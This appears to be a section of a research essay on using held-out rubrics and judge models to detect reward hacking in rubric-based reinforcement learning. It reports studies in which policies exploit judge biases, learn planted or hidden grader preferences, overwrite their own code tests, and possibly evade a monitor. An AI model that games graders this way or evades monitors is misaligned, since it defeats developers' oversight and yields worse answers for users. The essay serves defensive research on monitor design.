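How soon the held-out score falls also depends on what it measures. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, which used HealthBench's ordinary rubrics, a developer could have stopped near the peak at step 240. In ProRubric's repeat of its ordinary training, which was tested every 50 steps, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 at the first test, and it ended at 23.8. Stopping at the best checkpoint would have meant keeping the untrained model, so a developer who valued appropriateness would have had to change the reward.

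## When a held-out rubric fails as a monitor, and how to build a better one

A held-out rubric helps a developer decide when to stop training only if its score falls when the answers get worse. The score can keep rising as answers worsen for four reasons. The rubric's criteria may resemble those in the reward. The training judge may score both rubrics and make the same mistakes on each. Developers may check the held-out score so often that they select for it. The policy may learn to satisfy preferences that graders share, even if the reward never included them.

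### Criteria and judges too close to the reward

Training on one criterion also raises the score on its near-duplicates, so holding out one of a pair adds little information. Held-out criteria that resemble the training criteria less closely can also mislead. On HealthBench, scores on the conversation-specific criteria rose while scores on the consensus criteria collapsed. A developer can check for this before training by scoring a few hundred answers on both the training and held-out criteria. If the two scores are closely correlated, the held-out score will probably rise with the reward regardless of quality.

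Even very different held-out criteria are falsely reassuring if the judge becomes easier to fool. Suppose the share of held-out criteria that answers really meet falls from 50% to 45%, while the share of unmet criteria that the judge wrongly credits rises from 10% to 25%. The measured score then rises from 55% to about 59%.

The two judges' scores diverged in much the same way in Yang and colleagues' medical run without dropout, even though the test criteria were new to the policy.

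Replacing the training judge with another model helps only if the replacement is more accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the majority verdict of their three-model panel. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini gave false credit in 10.3% of cases and GPT-OSS-120B in 4.8%. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave false credit in 37.1% and wrongly withheld it in only 1.0%, so a monitor using it would score many bad answers highly.

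### Repeated use turns a monitor into a target

A held-out score is an unbiased estimate only if nobody has used it to shape the model. It becomes somewhat biased when a developer keeps a checkpoint, changes a setting or rewrites a rubric because of the score. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives the example of machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly adjust their models in response to their public leaderboard results. Their leaderboard scores can keep improving after their models have stopped getting better.

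Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the effect on pure noise. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, and put half in a training set and half in a holdout set. A simulated analyst used the holdout only to check which attributes correlated with the label in the same direction as in the training set, then combined 500 of those attributes into a classifier. No classifier can do better than 50% on random labels, but this one appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets.

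Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout. For each quantity the analyst wants to check, it compares the average in the training set with the average in the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which the analyst already knows. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the holdout average with some noise added. Each noisy answer uses up part of a budget that grows roughly with the square of the holdout's size, so doubling the holdout allows about four times as many of these answers. Without this protection, according to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of checks a holdout supports grows only in proportion to its size.

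Few rubric experiments have enough prompts for the formal guarantee. Keeping errors within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence would take more than 5,000 examples even in the most favourable case. The method also protects only against overfitting to the particular examples in the holdout, so it won't detect criteria that measure the wrong thing.

Limiting what a monitor reveals is still useful because it limits how much anyone can overfit to it. A second algorithm by Dwork and colleagues answers only yes or no. Suppose a monitor checks 20 checkpoints and reports only whether each one raises an alarm, and training stops at the first alarm. The monitor can then produce only 21 different records, which gives later decisions little to fit, whereas 20 exact scores would reveal much more.

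Checking 20 checkpoints in a single run is fairly mild reuse of a held-out rubric. The risk of overfitting to it is greater when a developer tries several rewards, revises the rubrics after every bad held-out score and keeps the version that looks best. A second set of prompts and criteria, left unused until the end, would show how much of the apparent improvement was real.

### How small a decline 300 prompts can show

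Mahmoud and colleagues tested each checkpoint on 300 prompts, so its average score can vary by chance. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of an average over $n$ prompts is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With an assumed standard deviation of 25 points and 300 prompts, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 points either way.

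A monitor needs to detect changes, which is easier if every checkpoint answers the same prompts. A question that is hard at one checkpoint tends to be hard at the next, and much of the variation cancels. The standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores on the same prompt. If $\rho$ is 0.6, the standard error is 1.3 points, and an observed fall has to exceed about 2.5 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. A real decline must be larger than that to be detected reliably. The table gives the decline that a monitor has an 80% chance of detecting under these assumptions.

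| Number of prompts | New prompts at each checkpoint | Same prompts at each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 3,000 | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |

Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge policy lost 1.6 points on HealthBench after its peak. A monitor with 300 prompts would detect a decline of that size only about a quarter of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,500 prompts. But 300 prompts would easily have been enough to detect the 20-point fall in appropriateness that ordinary rubric training caused within 50 steps in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

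Looking for a fall from the peak score adds a bias, because the highest score in a series is usually partly luck. If 20 checkpoints are equally good, the highest-scoring one will appear about 1.7 points better than it really is. A later score 1.7 points lower is then what we should expect if nothing has changed. Retesting the highest-scoring checkpoint and a later one on new prompts removes this bias.

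Adding prompts does not reduce a judge's systematic errors or the differences between training runs. Yang and colleagues' two identically configured dropout runs, for example, differed by 3.1 points.

### Tastes that the reward never included

A language model's pretraining data contains a lot about how people and other models grade answers. If training then rewards the model for pleasing a grader in some ways, it may start to please graders in other ways too. Scores on a held-out criterion that reflects a common taste could therefore rise without the answers becoming more useful.

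Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) produced this kind of generalization on purpose in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate even when it doesn't belong, or penalizing advice to see a doctor. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 520,000 generated documents set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered these errors. At this stage the model had learned about the errors but had not been trained to exploit them.

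Next, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first by having it imitate examples and then with 100 steps of reinforcement learning. They held out the other five, one of which was a preference for responses that follow a requested poem with extra rhymes about the task. The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it had the opportunity.

| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
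|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

Exploitation of the five held-out errors rose even more than exploitation of the trained ones, and two other choices of five held-out errors gave similar results. The researchers could recognize the rise as a bad sign because all five were faults. A held-out rubric that happened to reward the same features would have shown the same rise, from 17% to 45%, as an improvement.

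We can infer little about ordinary rubric training from the size of this effect. Marks and colleagues trained the model on half a million documents that list the judge's mistakes, which ordinary training does not include. When they skipped the documents, exploitation of the five held-out errors rose only from 17% to 20%. The examples for imitation also came from a model instructed to maximize its reward-model score, and the later training rewarded exploiting errors without measuring the quality of the answer. A few of the imitation examples accidentally contained held-out errors, although the model also learned to please reward models in a version that used only reinforcement learning.

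The mechanism could still operate more weakly elsewhere, because real text also describes graders' preferences. Wang and colleagues cite published research on language-model judges' preferences for long, flattering and self-certifying answers, and a policy's training data may have included such research before rubric training began. Marks and colleagues also tested a prompt that combined a news article about a newly discovered reward-model preference with an unrelated question. Training on the 47 errors made the model more likely to follow that preference than similar preferences attributed to other groups, even if it had never been trained on the invented documents. The researchers could not explain this effect, which was smaller on average than in the main experiment.

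Held-out criteria are therefore more informative when they go against graders' usual preferences. A policy that has learned to please graders tends to score well on "is well organized" and "advises seeing a doctor", but less well on "answers in under 100 words".

### Testing a monitor against a known onset

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began, so it is hard to tell whether a monitor detected it in time. Wang and colleagues can test this in CHERRL, the environment where they planted preferences in a judge, because they know which feature earns the bonus.

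They date the onset of hacking with two signals. The combined score, which includes the bonus, must exceed the ordinary rubric score by a set margin, and a set share of the highest-scoring answers must contain the planted feature. Twelve combinations of these thresholds give twelve candidate steps, and the most common one becomes the reference onset. The range of candidates shows how sudden the change was. A bonus for particular words on HealthBench gave candidates between steps 91 and 95, while a formatting bonus on an instruction-following dataset gave candidates between steps 301 and 443.

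Wang and colleagues tested several detectors on the six runs with hacking, without giving the detectors the ordinary rubric score or the bonus. Their own detector is an agent that receives the prompts, rubrics, answers and combined scores. It compares early and late answers to find a suspicious habit, measures how common that habit is at different steps, and then searches for the point where it began to spread. The best version found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the spread began fell outside the candidate range by a total of only 11 steps.

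A simpler monitor, which saw no scores, read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and giving it the combined score did not help. A friendly closing line looks harmless in one answer and suspicious only when nearly every answer ends with it, so a monitor has to compare answers over time. In another run, the simpler monitor flagged hacking at step 332, 146 steps before the reference onset at step 478.

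An early alarm could stop a healthy run. Two of the eight original runs never developed hacking, but Wang and colleagues report no detector results for them, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Tests of a monitor on CHERRL should include those two runs and some with no planted preference.

A developer could test a held-out rubric the same way, by scoring it at every checkpoint and counting the steps between the known onset and the first clear fall in the score. Wang and colleagues did not do this, but their benchmark results show how such a monitor might fail. On the instruction-following dataset, the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests precise instruction following, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest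 that the judging model may rate the hacked style more highly.

The choice of baseline can also hide the damage. A policy trained on HealthBench with a bonus for blessings scored 43.2 on that benchmark, slightly above the untrained model's 42.8 but well below the 47.4 reached by training without the bonus. A developer who compared it only with the untrained model would have concluded that training had done no harm.

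CHERRL's planted preferences are probably easier to detect than real ones, because each run has only one and it leaves an obvious trace. They are also strong, and reducing the bonus for particular words on HealthBench from 0.5 to 0.3 delayed the onset from step 91 to step 133. A language model assigns the ordinary rubric score, and in a small check its scores differed from the researchers' own by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. Averaging over many answers largely cancels random differences of that size, but it would not remove a consistent preference.

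### Which criteria to hold out

The way a developer chooses the held-out criteria determines which failures they can reveal. The examples below are invented for the warfarin question.

| Choice | Held-out example | What a falling score can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | The ibuprofen warning, taken from the existing rubric | Useful content that disappears when it earns nothing | Habits that earn points on both halves |
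| Split by meaning | Every criterion about danger signs | Gains confined to the rewarded topics | Faults that the whole rubric ignores |
| Other authors | A pharmacist's own rubric for the question | Reliance on the first author's wording and priorities | Anything that both authors overlook |
| Other qualities | Names a suitable painkiller in the first two sentences | A loss of directness as answers grow | Whether the loss was worth the added content |
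| Errors to avoid | Does not suggest stopping warfarin | New harmful advice | Errors that nobody listed |

A random split is the easiest choice, since nobody has to write anything new. It is also the weakest, because both halves come from the same author and tend to reward the same style. Splitting the criteria by meaning reduces this overlap, provided the groups reflect how answers score as well as how the criteria are worded.

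New authors help most when they have different priorities. In HealthBench, what the criteria checked mattered more than who wrote them. A developer with a limited budget should therefore probably spend it on criteria that check other qualities and errors, and use a random split only as an inexpensive extra check. The held-out set also needs a criterion that requires the central decision, as does a reward that penalizes errors.

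Thinking of errors is the hard part of listing them, so *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to search for them before training. An attacker model writes an answer that is meant to earn full marks despite a serious fault. One judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms that the fault is real and substantially lowers the quality. Another model then revises the rubric, and the change is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer approves the change. In one example, a rubric for a question about France's capital gave full marks to an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia.

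After up to seven rounds, the revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. When the models looked for weaknesses without writing out the bad answers, the average was only 71.7%. Writing out a bad answer seems to make it easier to see what a rubric lacks.

*Rubric Armor* adds these criteria to the reward, but a developer could keep some of them for the monitor. The search will still miss faults that the attacker does not produce or the judge does not recognize. The experiments do not test whether criteria found this way catch hacking early in training.

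### When to add another judge

Held-out criteria, however well chosen, cannot reveal errors made by the judge that applies them. If the training judge is weak or lenient, a stronger judge should score the same answers on the same held-out criteria from the start of training. A widening gap between the two judges' scores suggests that the policy is exploiting the weaker judge.

Agreement between judges using the same rubric does not show that the answers are good. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong training judge, a second judge using the rubric would not have revealed a problem, although judges without the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model. Judging without a rubric is therefore most useful when the rubric-based scores agree and keep rising, because the remaining danger is that the rubric omits something.

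Having one model compare each answer with the untrained model's also takes far fewer calls. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel needs three calls for every criterion of every prompt, so 300 prompts with 30 criteria each would take 27,000 calls per checkpoint. The comparison would take 300, or 600 if the model sees every pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer that comes first. A developer could run it often and save the full panel for checkpoints where something looks wrong. The Arena-Hard result suggests that a judge without a rubric has biases too, so people should read a sample of answers when the measures disagree.

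### What happens when the monitor enters the reward

If the reward penalizes a fault that a monitor has found, the policy receives feedback on whatever the monitor measures, including its mistakes. A good score from the monitor then no longer shows that the fault has gone. This doubt also applies to the Qwen team's figures for their coding monitor.

Training against an accurate monitor can still work. In experiments with Qwen3-4B on programming problems, a loophole let the policy replace the function that tested its code. Without a monitor, the policy learned to use the loophole, and about 79% of its answers to evaluation problems passed only the tests it had written itself. A penalty based on a perfectly accurate monitor kept that share near zero, and the resulting policy solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

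Less accurate monitors gave mixed results. When the researchers made the perfect monitor wrong 10% of the time, 15% of answers were hacks on average, because one run learned to use the loophole. But a probe, a simple classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, prevented all hacking even though it was right only about 80% of the time during training. A language-model judge classified only about half of the answers correctly, but it caught most of the hacks and gave some protection. It also penalized many honest answers, and the policy learned less about programming. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a penalty will work, because it matters which answers the monitor gets wrong.

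In the runs where hacking spread despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. The policy may have learned to evade the monitor, but there were too few such runs to be sure.

These researchers could check every monitor against a full set of correct tests. Medical advice has no such tests, so a developer who puts a monitor into the reward needs a different measure of the same fault that stays out of the reward. For example, if the reward uses a grader model to penalize needless sentences, people can count the needless sentences in a sample of answers from each checkpoint. If the grader's count falls and the human count does not, the policy has learned to write needless sentences that the grader misses.
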